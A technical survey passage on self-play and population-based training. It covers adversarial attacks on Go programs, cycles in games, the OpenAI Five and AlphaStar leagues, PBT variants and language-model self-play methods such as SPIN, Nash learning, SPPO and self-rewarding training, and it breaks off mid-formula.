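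Measuring progress against many past versions has the same limitation. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a Go program trained without a gate or a tree search. During training, the latest network played networks sampled from its history, and the researchers added up its win rates over time. After five months, the total was still rising in nearly a straight line, which they took as a sign of steady improvement.

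That reading needs some caution, because a program that had stopped improving could still beat its old versions and keep adding to such a total. The curve also doesn't show how strong the program is. To measure that, Liu and Wang entered QZero on an online platform, where it settled at 5 dan against human players. They estimate its rating at 2,000 to 2,100, compared with 3,600 to 3,800 for top professionals.

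### Weaknesses that self-play leaves untested

If two copies of a program misjudge the same kind of position, neither can take advantage of the other's mistake. They may never reach such a position, because neither has a reason to steer toward it. More self-play then does little to correct the error, and a promotion match against the previous version doesn't expose it either.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a serious weakness of this kind in KataGo. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. With less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, the adversary learned to win more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It won by leading KataGo into blunders that a human player would avoid. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more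 than it needs to beat any human, the adversary still won 72 percent of games.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses even to amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, so a single rating for each player can't account for all three results. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. This circular relationship exists despite KataGo's strength, although some researchers had expected such relationships to fade as players get stronger.

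Fixed outside opponents would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Wu measured KataGo's strength in about 21,000 games involving Leela Zero and ELF. Such games are a much better guide to ordinary playing strength than a chain of promotion matches. But Wang and colleagues found that their adversary also beat other superhuman Go programs it had never trained against. Programs trained in similar ways can share a weakness, and finding it requires an opponent that looks for mistakes rather than one that simply plays well.

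Repairing the weakness has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- **Practice on known weaknesses.** KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games from positions like those in the attack. The resulting program resisted the original adversary, but a newly trained one won 65 percent of games against a December 2023 version that used 4,096 search steps per move.
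- **Repeated attack and defense.** The researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, the final version usually beat every adversary it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, then won 81 percent of games against it at 512 search steps per move.
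- **A different kind of network.** They trained a professional-level program with another neural network design, and it had the same weakness.

The second experiment is especially relevant to gating because the final version's strong record against all its past opponents was a poor predictor of its results against the next one. With the defense, attacks became harder when the program searched more, but the defense didn't generalize to small variations that humans handle easily.

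Tseng and colleagues ruled out the network design and name self-play as a likely remaining cause. They suggest that a program has little reason to explore when its opponent is equally strong and reasons the same way. They argue by elimination, since they didn't train a comparable program without self-play. Their second defense also complicates the argument, because the defender played 18 percent of its games in each round against an adversary instead of a copy of itself and still lost to a new attack.

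## Populations: leagues of past players and selection by rate of improvement

A trainer can keep many versions of a policy instead of one. Some developers use old versions as opponents, so that a new version has to beat more than its immediate predecessor. Others train many networks in parallel, without having them play each other, and regularly replace the worst with copies of the best. Using old versions as opponents changes which behavior earns reward, whereas replacing weak networks changes only which networks keep training.

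### Winning every match and getting nowhere

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock and trains against a copy of itself. It learns to play paper, which beats rock. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that learns rock. Each new version beats the one before it in every game, so it would pass even a strict promotion test, but after three promotions the program plays exactly as it did at the start.

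Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a continuous version of this called the disc game. Each agent is a point in a disc, and the score of agent $v = (v_1, v_2)$ against agent $w = (w_1, w_2)$ is

$$\phi(v,w) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1 = |v|\,|w|\sin\theta ,$$

where $|v|$ and $|w|$ are the agents' distances from the center and $\theta$ is the counterclockwise angle from $v$ to $w$. A positive score means that $v$ wins. An agent therefore beats everyone less than half a turn counterclockwise from it and loses to everyone less than half a turn clockwise. Three agents spaced equally around the disc play rock-paper-scissors.

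The strongest reply to any opponent is at the edge of the disc, a quarter turn clockwise from that opponent. The table shows what happens if every new version is the strongest reply to the one before it.

| Version | Position on the disc | Against the previous version | Against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 o'clock | – | – |
| 2 | 3 o'clock | Wins | Wins |
| 3 | 6 o'clock | Wins | Ties |
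| 4 | 9 o'clock | Wins | Loses |
| 5 | 12 o'clock | Wins | Ties (same agent) |

No agent in this game is better than any other overall. An agent that beats one opponent loses by the same margin to the opponent on the opposite side of the disc, so its average score over the whole disc is zero. Only the agent at the center can't be beaten, because it ties with everyone. Self-play in small steps moves away from the center, because training against a copy pushes an agent at a right angle to the line from the center, and each step takes it slightly farther out.

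Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the score is the difference between the two agents' ratings. In the cyclic part, every agent's scores average zero, as in the disc game. Most games have both parts. If a game is purely transitive, a new version that beats the previous one has improved. In a mixed game, a new version might lose 0.1 in rating but gain 0.3 from the cyclic part when it plays its predecessor, so it wins by 0.2. If its successors do the same, the program's rating keeps falling even though each version beats the one before it.

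Cycles are common in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information, such as poker. Go has neither, but it still has at least one cycle, the one among the amateurs, KataGo and its adversary.

### Keeping old versions as opponents

A trainer can break the cycle by making each new version play the old ones too. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors program has just learned paper, and its next opponent is equally likely to be the rock version or the paper version. Paper is still the best choice, because it beats rock and ties with itself, while scissors beats paper but loses to rock. Scissors becomes the best choice only when paper is more than twice as common as rock in the pool.

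Game theorists use the term fictitious self-play for training against an equal mixture of all past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy plays each move a third of the time. The newest version alone may still be easy to beat.

Balduzzi and colleagues used Colonel Blotto, a game in which both players divide limited forces among several battlefields, to compare self-play with training new agents against a mixture of earlier ones. Training against a mixture greatly outperformed self-play, whether the mixture weighted all earlier agents equally or favored those hardest to exploit.

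### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained a program called OpenAI Five to play it without using any human games. The program played against its latest version in 80 percent of training games and against older versions in the other 20 percent (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI included the older versions to prevent "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to play against most opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its last version.

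The trainer added the current agent to the pool every ten iterations and gave each past version $i$ a quality score $q_i$. It then picked version $i$ with a probability $p_i$ proportional to $e^{q_i}$. If the past version won, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the trainer applied

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{0.01}{N p_i},$$

where $N$ is the number of past versions. Dividing by $p_i$ makes up for the fact that the trainer picks some versions more often than others. Over many games against past versions, a version's score falls at an average rate of $0.01/N$ times the current agent's win rate against it. Versions that can still win remain likely opponents, and versions that always lose fade out.

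Berner and colleagues also use the pool to judge how fast the agent is improving. During rapid progress, old versions quickly become useless as opponents, and the trainer picks mostly recent ones. When progress slows, it picks from a much longer history, as it did later in OpenAI Five's training. The spread of these choices is more informative than a win rate against the latest copy. But old versions can also remain competitive because the agent has forgotten how to beat them, so a wide spread doesn't necessarily mean that training is close to its limit.

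In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games, counting 3,140 that its opponents abandoned. Berner and colleagues chose many details of the system without fully testing the alternatives, and these results don't show how much playing against its old versions contributed.

### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar provides better evidence, because its developers tested different kinds of opponents separately. It plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player builds an army and sees only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setup. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they also recorded each agent's lowest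 win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents during training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favoring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play produced a strong agent, but there was usually some old version that beat it more often than not. Agents that played only past versions forgot much less, but they were hundreds of points weaker after the same amount of training. Mixing the two kinds of opponent prevented most of the forgetting without weakening the agent.

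The trainer favored hard opponents by picking each one with a probability proportional to $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against it and $p$ is a positive constant. If $p$ is 2 and the agent beats three opponents 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time, it plays them in about 1, 23 and 76 percent of games. It never plays an opponent it always beats. If all opponents were equally likely, an agent could keep a high average win rate while ignoring one rare strategy that always beats it. Weighting by difficulty makes that strategy the agent's most frequent opponent.

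Past versions of an agent share many of its blind spots, so the full system also trained opponents solely to find weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues call the whole collection a league. Twelve agents trained in it, four for each of the game's three playable races, and the system regularly added frozen copies of them as permanent players. After 44 days, the league had almost 900 players.

- **Main agents** (three) were the ones DeepMind wanted to be strong. They spent 35 percent of their games on self-play and 50 percent on past players, favoring the hardest. The other 15 percent went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
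- **Main exploiters** (three) trained to beat the current main agents, practicing on older versions when they were losing too often. Once one beat all three main agents more than 70 percent of the time, or ran out of time, the trainer saved a copy and reset it to a policy that imitated human players.
- **League exploiters** (six) looked for strategies that beat everyone in the league. The trainer reset them a quarter of the time after saving a copy.

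The main exploiters resemble the adversary that beat KataGo, except that they attacked throughout training and the main agents could respond. In the simplified setup, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A separate measure, which evaluates each league's best mixture of players, rose from 6 to 35 and then to 62 percent. The test agents used for the ratings included 20 league exploiters from a full run, so familiarity with that kind of opponent may explain part of the rating gain.

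Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the league's players, requiring a win rate of at least 70 percent at each step. They found about 3,000,000 cycles that included an exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. The larger number of exploiters explains only part of the difference. If all twelve agents had saved the same number of copies, one trio in 64 would consist only of main agents, and if cycles were spread evenly across trios, nearly 50,000 would involve only main agents.

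The league's main agents also improved against 17 held-out agents that followed particular human strategies, and the main exploiters became less successful over time. The exploiters' decline is useful evidence because they kept restarting from the same policy, so it doesn't depend on comparing the main agents with their own past.

In anonymous online games, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games don't measure how well it would perform against someone who played it repeatedly to find weaknesses. AlphaStar also relied heavily on a fixed reference, a policy trained on 971,000 human games. Its agents started from that policy and received a penalty for straying from it. In a simplified setup, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of only 149.

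### How much cycling there is in chess

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for cycles in more than one billion online games between people. They grouped players by rating, calculated each group's average result against every other group, and counted the sets of three groups in which A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Cycles were most common at ratings of 1300 to 1700 and rarer among weaker and stronger players.

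They then simulated learning with a limited memory. Starting from a pool of the weakest groups, they repeatedly replaced the oldest group with one that beat the pool on average. This reliably reached strong play when the pool held at least 50 groups. They conclude that training a program to play games like chess requires a large and diverse population. However, AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing only against its latest version.

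The amount of cycling is uncertain because of how Sanjaya and colleagues measured it. Each rating group combines thousands of people with different styles, so a cycle between groups is not a cycle between strategies. They counted any positive average as a win, whereas the AlphaStar count required 70 percent. Groups with neighboring ratings are almost equally strong, so chance alone can decide which comes out ahead. When two groups had never met, they filled in the result the ratings predicted, and such predictions cannot form a cycle. Missing matches are most likely at very low and very high ratings, where there are few players, so filling them in may explain some of the decline in cycling there.

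### Population-based training

Populations can also help choose hyperparameters, the settings that engineers usually fix before training. One of the most important is the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, often called PBT, that adjusts these settings while the networks train.

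The trainer starts 10 to 80 networks, called workers, with different random hyperparameters. As the workers train, the trainer regularly scores them all on the same fixed objective, such as accuracy on held-out examples. Each worker in the bottom 20 percent then replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random worker in the top 20 percent. The trainer multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and the worker resumes training. The objective is an absolute standard, and the trainer compares workers only to choose which to copy and which to replace.

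Jaderberg and colleagues compared PBT with random search, which trains the same number of networks with random settings and keeps the best. PBT raised average performance from 93 to 106 percent of human level on a set of 3D tasks and from 147 to 181 percent on four Atari games. On small StarCraft II tasks, it raised performance only from 36 to 39 percent. They acknowledged that PBT is greedy, meaning it favors whatever looks best now.

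### Why the current leader can be the wrong choice

A high learning rate lets a network make large changes, but it also keeps the weights from settling into a good solution. Lowering the rate lets them settle, which raises accuracy immediately but slows later progress. Suppose two workers have both reached 60 percent accuracy. One lowers its learning rate, jumps to 66 percent and then barely improves. The other keeps its rate high and has reached 62 percent when PBT compares them. PBT overwrites the second worker, even though it might have climbed to 70 percent and then gained six more points by lowering its rate.

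*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) demonstrated this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled photographs. The standard hand-tuned schedule starts with a high learning rate and divides it by ten after 30, 60 and 80 passes through the data. PBT began lowering the rate almost immediately and ended with much lower accuracy.

### Selecting for the rate of improvement

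FIRE PBT relies on the assumption that if two networks perform about equally well and train with similar hyperparameters, the one improving faster will end up better.

FIRE PBT divides the workers into several subpopulations. One is greedy and ranks its members by current accuracy, as in PBT. Members of the others, called parents, are ranked by how quickly their weights would improve under the greedy group's hyperparameters. To measure this, a separate worker called an evaluator copies a parent's weights and trains them for a while with the hyperparameters of the best greedy worker. In the learning-rate example, this tests how much a network would gain if its learning rate fell now. With three or more subpopulations, each one supplies weights to the next, so the final network has been trained with a sequence of hyperparameters.

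The trainer compares two evaluators' curves in four steps:

1. Smooth both curves to reduce the effect of noise.
2. Take the starting accuracy of the curve that begins higher, and find where the other curve first reaches it.
3. From those two points, keep an equal number of training steps on each curve.
4. Compare the best accuracy each network reached within its section.

Suppose network A starts at 50 percent and reaches 62 percent after 200 steps and 66 percent after 500. Network B starts at 62 percent and reaches 69 percent after 300 steps. On average, A gained 3.2 points per hundred steps and B gained 2.3. But starting from 62 percent, A gained four points in 300 steps and B gained seven, so FIRE PBT ranks B higher.

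Matching on performance matters because improvement is easy from a bad start. If the trainer ranked networks on their average rate of improvement, a network with damaged weights could win by regaining performance that the others had never lost. Repeated copying would then fill the population with poor starting points. Rewarding a better second attempt can similarly encourage a poor first attempt, but here selection would favor poor starts even though no worker earns a reward for doing badly. With matching, a network gets no credit for progress below the other's starting level.

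Sometimes one curve lies entirely above the other, so there is nothing to match. Dalibard and Jaderberg then assume that learning curves flatten as they rise. If the higher network is improving faster now, it should still be improving faster when the lower one reaches its level, because the lower one will have slowed by then. The trainer therefore shifts the higher curve down by various amounts and repeats the comparison. If the higher network wins at any shift, it counts as the faster improver. Otherwise the pair counts as a tie.

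### Deciding when an evaluator has failed

An evaluator's weights replace those of the greedy worker it is competing with only if the evaluator is convincingly improving faster. The trainer lines up the matched sections of their two curves and counts the points at which the evaluator is higher. It then calculates the probability of a count at least that high if each point were a coin flip, and requires it to be below 0.01. With 12 points, being higher at 11 is enough (0.003), but being higher at 10 is not (0.019). The evaluator's best score must also be higher than the worker's.

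The same test decides when to give up. After $T$ training steps, the trainer stops an evaluator whose probability exceeds

$$0.01 + \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}\right).$$

At the start, this limit is above 1, so no evaluator can fail. Halfway to $T_{\max}$ it is 0.51, which removes evaluators that are not clearly better than a coin flip. At $T_{\max}$, which was 7,200 steps on ImageNet, an evaluator stops unless its evidence is convincing. It also stops if the curves still don't overlap after that point.

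The 0.01 shouldn't be read as a 1 percent error rate. Neighboring points on a learning curve are not independent, since a network that is ahead at one point will probably be ahead at the next. The trainer also repeats the test as training continues, which makes a false positive more likely.

### Results on ImageNet

Dalibard and Jaderberg ran each method five times and extracted the learning-rate schedule that had produced the best network. They then trained a new network from scratch with that schedule and measured its accuracy on separate test images.

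| Source of the schedule | Workers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PBT | 50 | 71.7% |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 76.0% |
| FIRE PBT | 36 | 76.4% |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 76.5% |
| Hand-tuned, with random search over its overall scale | 50 | 76.6% |

FIRE PBT recovered almost all of the accuracy that PBT lost, even with fewer than half as many workers, and matched the hand-tuned schedule. In training two simulated robots to walk, it learned faster and reached higher final performance than both PBT and random search. Each 50-worker ImageNet experiment used 50 times the computation of a single training run, so the method makes most sense when nobody already knows a good schedule.

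The experimenters used improvement rate here to predict final accuracy, which remained the goal. They still ranked members of the greedy subpopulation by accuracy and chose the final network the same way.

### Waiting longer instead of forecasting

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) consider FIRE PBT's assumption too strong, and argue in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (MF-PBT) that the best way to judge long-term performance is to wait and measure it. MF-PBT splits 32 agents into four subpopulations that select every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million training steps. Frequent selection adapts quickly, while infrequent selection gives agents time to recover from a slow start.

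Agents also copy from other subpopulations, under rules that depend on which group is faster. When an agent from a slower group does better than a weak agent in a faster group, the weak agent copies the better agent's weights and hyperparameters. When the better agent is from the faster group, the weak agent copies only the weights and takes its hyperparameters from the best agent in its own group. A fast group can thus pass on a good solution without passing on a learning rate that it lowered too soon.

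The table shows average rewards on five simulated robots, over seven runs that exclude the highest and lowest quarters of results.

| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | MF-PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion steps | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 9,266 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,579 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
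| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 7,115 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,154 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 3,852 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

PBT was ahead of random search on three robots after 50 million steps but behind on four after a billion, even though random search never copies a successful agent. On Walker2D, PBT's reward grew about 1 percent over the last 950 million steps, while random search's more than doubled. MF-PBT led on every robot at both points.

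Lowering the learning rate too early explains only part of PBT's failure. Doulazmi and colleagues also ran PBT with the same fixed hyperparameters for every agent, so that selection copied only weights. On some robots, it still did worse than agents trained independently. Repeated copying had filled the population with near-identical agents, leaving few alternatives when the early leader got stuck.

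Selecting less often also helped ordinary PBT, but the best interval depended on the robot. It was 50 million steps for Humanoid and 25 million for HalfCheetah. MF-PBT did about as well as the best single interval or better, without the developer having to know which interval was best.

Doulazmi and colleagues did not compare MF-PBT with FIRE PBT, citing the compute needed for the ImageNet experiment, the lack of public code and missing details about how FIRE PBT smooths learning curves. Dalibard and Jaderberg's FIRE PBT paper does specify the smoothing method, but the other two reasons are valid. It is therefore still unclear whether a trainer does better by forecasting from the rate of improvement or by waiting longer before each selection.

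## Language models trained against their own earlier versions

When two versions of a Go program play each other, the rules determine who won. Most of what language models write has no such rules, so a developer who wants a model to compete with its earlier versions also needs a way to judge which version's output is better. Existing methods differ mainly in what they keep fixed while the model improves.

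| Method | What stays fixed | What changes with the model |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Human-written answers, which always win | The losing answers |
| Nash learning | A judge, and the initial model as an anchor | The opponent |
| SPPO | A judge | The opponent, and the model that each update starts from |
| Self-rewarding | The prompts and the judging instructions | The judge and both answers |
| Proposer and solver | In some versions, a program that checks answers | The problems |

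### Human answers as the permanent winner

SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model without a judge. In each round, the current model answers prompts that already have human-written answers. SPIN labels the human answer the winner and the model's answer the loser, whatever their quality, and trains on these pairs with DPO. The improved model then writes the losing answers for the next round.

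For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the DPO update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\hat r$ measures how far this round's training has already shifted the model toward the winner and away from the loser. At the start of a round, $\hat r$ is zero and the factor in front of the bracket is $\beta/2$. The factor shrinks as the model learns the pair.

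In SPIN, the losing answers are samples from the policy itself, so their term in the formula averages zero at the start of a round, by the same proof as for baselines. Each round therefore begins as plain imitation of the human answers. If the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, the winning term averages zero too, and training doesn't change the model. SPIN therefore stops improving the model once it matches the human answers and can't train it to surpass them.

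In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested SPIN on Llama3.1-8B by comparing the model's answers to the AlpacaEval 2.0 prompts with GPT-4's. The starting model won 6.0 percent of comparisons, and after four rounds of SPIN it won 6.8 percent. They attribute the small gain to SPIN's fixed winning answers. The starting model had also already learned from 5,000 answers in the same collection, so it may have had little left to imitate.

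### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

Nash learning keeps the judge fixed instead of the winning answers. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a preference model, which reads two answers to the same prompt and estimates the probability $\mathcal P(y \succ y')$ that a person would prefer the first. They then looked for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \mathcal P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

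which does as well as possible against its worst opponent. People prefer its answers at least half the time, whatever policy it faces. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by switching to another policy.

Such a policy exists even when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 30 percent of people prefer answer B to A, 35 percent prefer A to C, and 35 percent prefer C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. An ordinary reward model gives A the highest score by a slight margin, so a policy that maximizes reward always answers A. If the first group grew to 36 percent and the others shrank to 32 percent each, that policy would switch entirely to B. The Nash policy answers A and B 35 percent of the time each and C 30 percent of the time, and small changes in the sizes of the groups change these percentages only slightly.

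To train toward this policy, Munos and colleagues sampled one answer $y$ from the current policy and another, $y'$, from an opponent, and used the advantage

$$\mathcal P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the frozen initial policy and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty for leaving it. The ½ is a baseline. The opponent was a blend of the two policies, with probabilities proportional to $\pi^{1-\beta}\mu^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$, the policy plays itself, and with $\beta = 1$, it always plays the initial policy.

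They tested the method on summarizing Reddit posts. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged the trained policies against each other, with 2,000 comparisons per pair and a margin of error of up to 2.3 points. The last two columns show results against an ordinary RLHF policy and against the policy trained by pure self-play.

| Weight of the initial policy in the opponent ($\beta$) | Beats initial policy | Beats RLHF | Beats self-play |
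|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (initial policy only) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The RLHF policy had the highest win rate over the initial policy, 99.0 percent. But all the trained policies beat the initial policy almost every time, and further wins against such a weak opponent are poor evidence of progress or of which policy is best. For example, the policy trained only against the initial policy lost about four in five comparisons to the self-play policy.

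Mixing in a small amount of the initial policy gave the best results. A weight of 0.125 clearly beat self-play, 0.375 beat it by a smaller margin, and 0.25 roughly tied with it. Munos and colleagues describe the experiment as an illustration of the method, not a comparison of methods, because the RLHF policy also learned from a different kind of model.

They suggest that the policy trained only against the initial one suffered from "preference hacking", meaning it learned to exploit the preference model's judgments of that particular opponent. But a policy that had done this should score very well against the initial policy when scored by the training judge, and this one scored 0.933, the lowest of all the trained policies, while self-play scored 0.981. The more likely problem is that the initial policy became too weak an opponent to learn from, since almost every answer beat it and earned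 close to the full reward. Preference as Reward relies on the same saturation of the reward to restrain the policy.

Nash learning still lacks the protection that Go programs have. Its preference model stays fixed during training, but it is a learned approximation of human preferences. It agreed with human ratings on about 78 percent of test pairs, compared with 76 percent for a reward model of the same size.

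### SPPO and the average policy

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) also uses a fixed judge, but each round's opponent is simply the policy from the round before. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from the update

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\, e^{\eta\, \mathcal P(y \,\succ\, \pi_t \mid x)} ,$$

where $\mathcal P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)$ is the answer's win rate against the current policy and $\eta$ is the step size. Answers that usually win become more likely, at the expense of those that usually lose.

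In practice, they sample several answers per prompt, estimate each one's win rate against the others, and train the policy so that

$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)} \approx \eta\left(\mathcal P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x) - \tfrac12\right).$$

SPPO uses win rates within a group, as Pref-GRPO does for images, but it doesn't divide them by their spread. If the judge rates all the answers as equally good, every win rate is one half and the policy doesn't change.

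Wu and colleagues prove that the *average* of the policies from all $T$ rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. With a suitable step size, no opponent can beat this average by more than a margin that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the margin takes four times as many rounds. The theorem doesn't cover the last policy, which is the one a developer would normally release. To use the average, the developer would have to keep every round's model and pick one at random for each prompt.

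When answers beat each other in a cycle, the latest policy can circle the equilibrium and slowly drift away from it, as in the disc game, even while the average over all rounds stays close.

Nash learning has a stronger guarantee than SPPO for its last policy because its opponent and its penalty both include the frozen initial policy. In a simplified version of the method, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. The bound is loose when the penalty is weak (small $\tau$). This equilibrium also takes the penalty into account, so it is closer to the initial policy than SPPO's equilibrium is.

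In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove that a simple form of self-play converges, including its last policy, if the penalty for leaving the reference policy is strong enough. For weaker penalties, they also anchor the policy to a recent version of itself. The reference policy limits how far the model can drift from where it started, and the recent version keeps successive updates from overshooting. Their practical method, Nash Prox, uses a running average of past weights as the recent version.

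SPPO has no fixed anchor, but it worked well over the length of training that Wu and colleagues tried. It raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of Mistral-7B-Instruct by more than 11 points, to 28.5 percent, using a judge with only 0.4 billion parameters. They report that repeated DPO with the same judge tended to lower scores on other benchmarks, while SPPO's gains were consistent.

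### Why self-rewarding training stalls

In self-rewarding training, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the judge changes too. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them from 0 to 5 using written instructions, and trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The improved model then writes and scores the answers for the next round.

The DPO formula shows how this can stall. The bracket contains the difference between the gradients for the winning and losing answers. If the two answers become nearly the same, so do their gradients, and the update shrinks toward zero. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. In their experiments with Llama3.1-8B, these representations grew more alike from round to round, and the gap in quality between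 winners and losers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank by a factor of nine.

A model whose answers are all excellent would stall in the same way as one whose answers are all mediocre, because both have lost the variety needed for a useful comparison.

Wang and colleagues keep the answers apart by drawing losers from the initial model. Each round has four steps:

1. The current and initial models each write seven answers, and the current model scores all fourteen.
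2. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the winner, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the loser.
3. Training on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model. It writes seven more answers, and its best one replaces the winner if it scores higher.
4. The current model trains on the upgraded pairs.

The table shows AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, starting from 6.0 percent. Each round of the full method trains two models, so two rounds take about as much training as four rounds of the other methods.

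| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Losers from the initial model | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| Full method | 19.1% | 29.4% | – | – |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the old losing answers, since the future model adds only 0.4 points for the same computation. Choosing the loser from fourteen answers instead of seven would widen the gap between winning and losing answers even if both models were identical. They are identical in the first round, and the gain there is only 0.6 points, so the later gains must come mostly from the current model improving while the initial one stays fixed.

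Ordinary self-rewarding training slowed in this experiment, but its win rate was still rising in the fourth round. Its scores on two other benchmarks had slipped slightly by then. The fix helped a 70-billion-parameter model much less, raising its win rate from 32.9 to 33.7 percent. When Wang and colleagues replaced the model's own scores with those of a separate 13-billion-parameter judge, both methods improved, so the judge's quality was another limit.

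Training only against the initial policy did badly in the Nash learning experiment because the reward measured whether an answer beat that policy, which soon became too easy. These results don't contradict that finding, because the current model still has to pick its best answer out of seven, so the winning answer in each pair stays informative. The experiments ran for only a few rounds of training, so they can't show whether that would last.

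### What self-rewarding theory guarantees

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask why the method improves models. They simplify the judge by using an answer's log probability under the current model as its reward, so answers the model is already more likely to give earn higher rewards.

With exact updates, this rule only sharpens the model's existing distribution over answers. If $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy, the best new policy is proportional to $\pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the model gives three answers probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. One round squares and rescales them to 66, 24 and 11 percent, and a second makes them 87, 11 and 2 percent. The most likely answer never changes, so if it was wrong at the start, the model gives that wrong answer a probability of 87 percent after two rounds.

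This simplified version works, in the sense of the paper's theorem, when the model becomes confident in its own top answer. The theorem limits the share of prompts on which the model still gives that answer a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share is at most

$$\frac{a + b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n}, \qquad\text{with}\quad a = c^{-1/2} \quad\text{and}\quad b_T = \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\,\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

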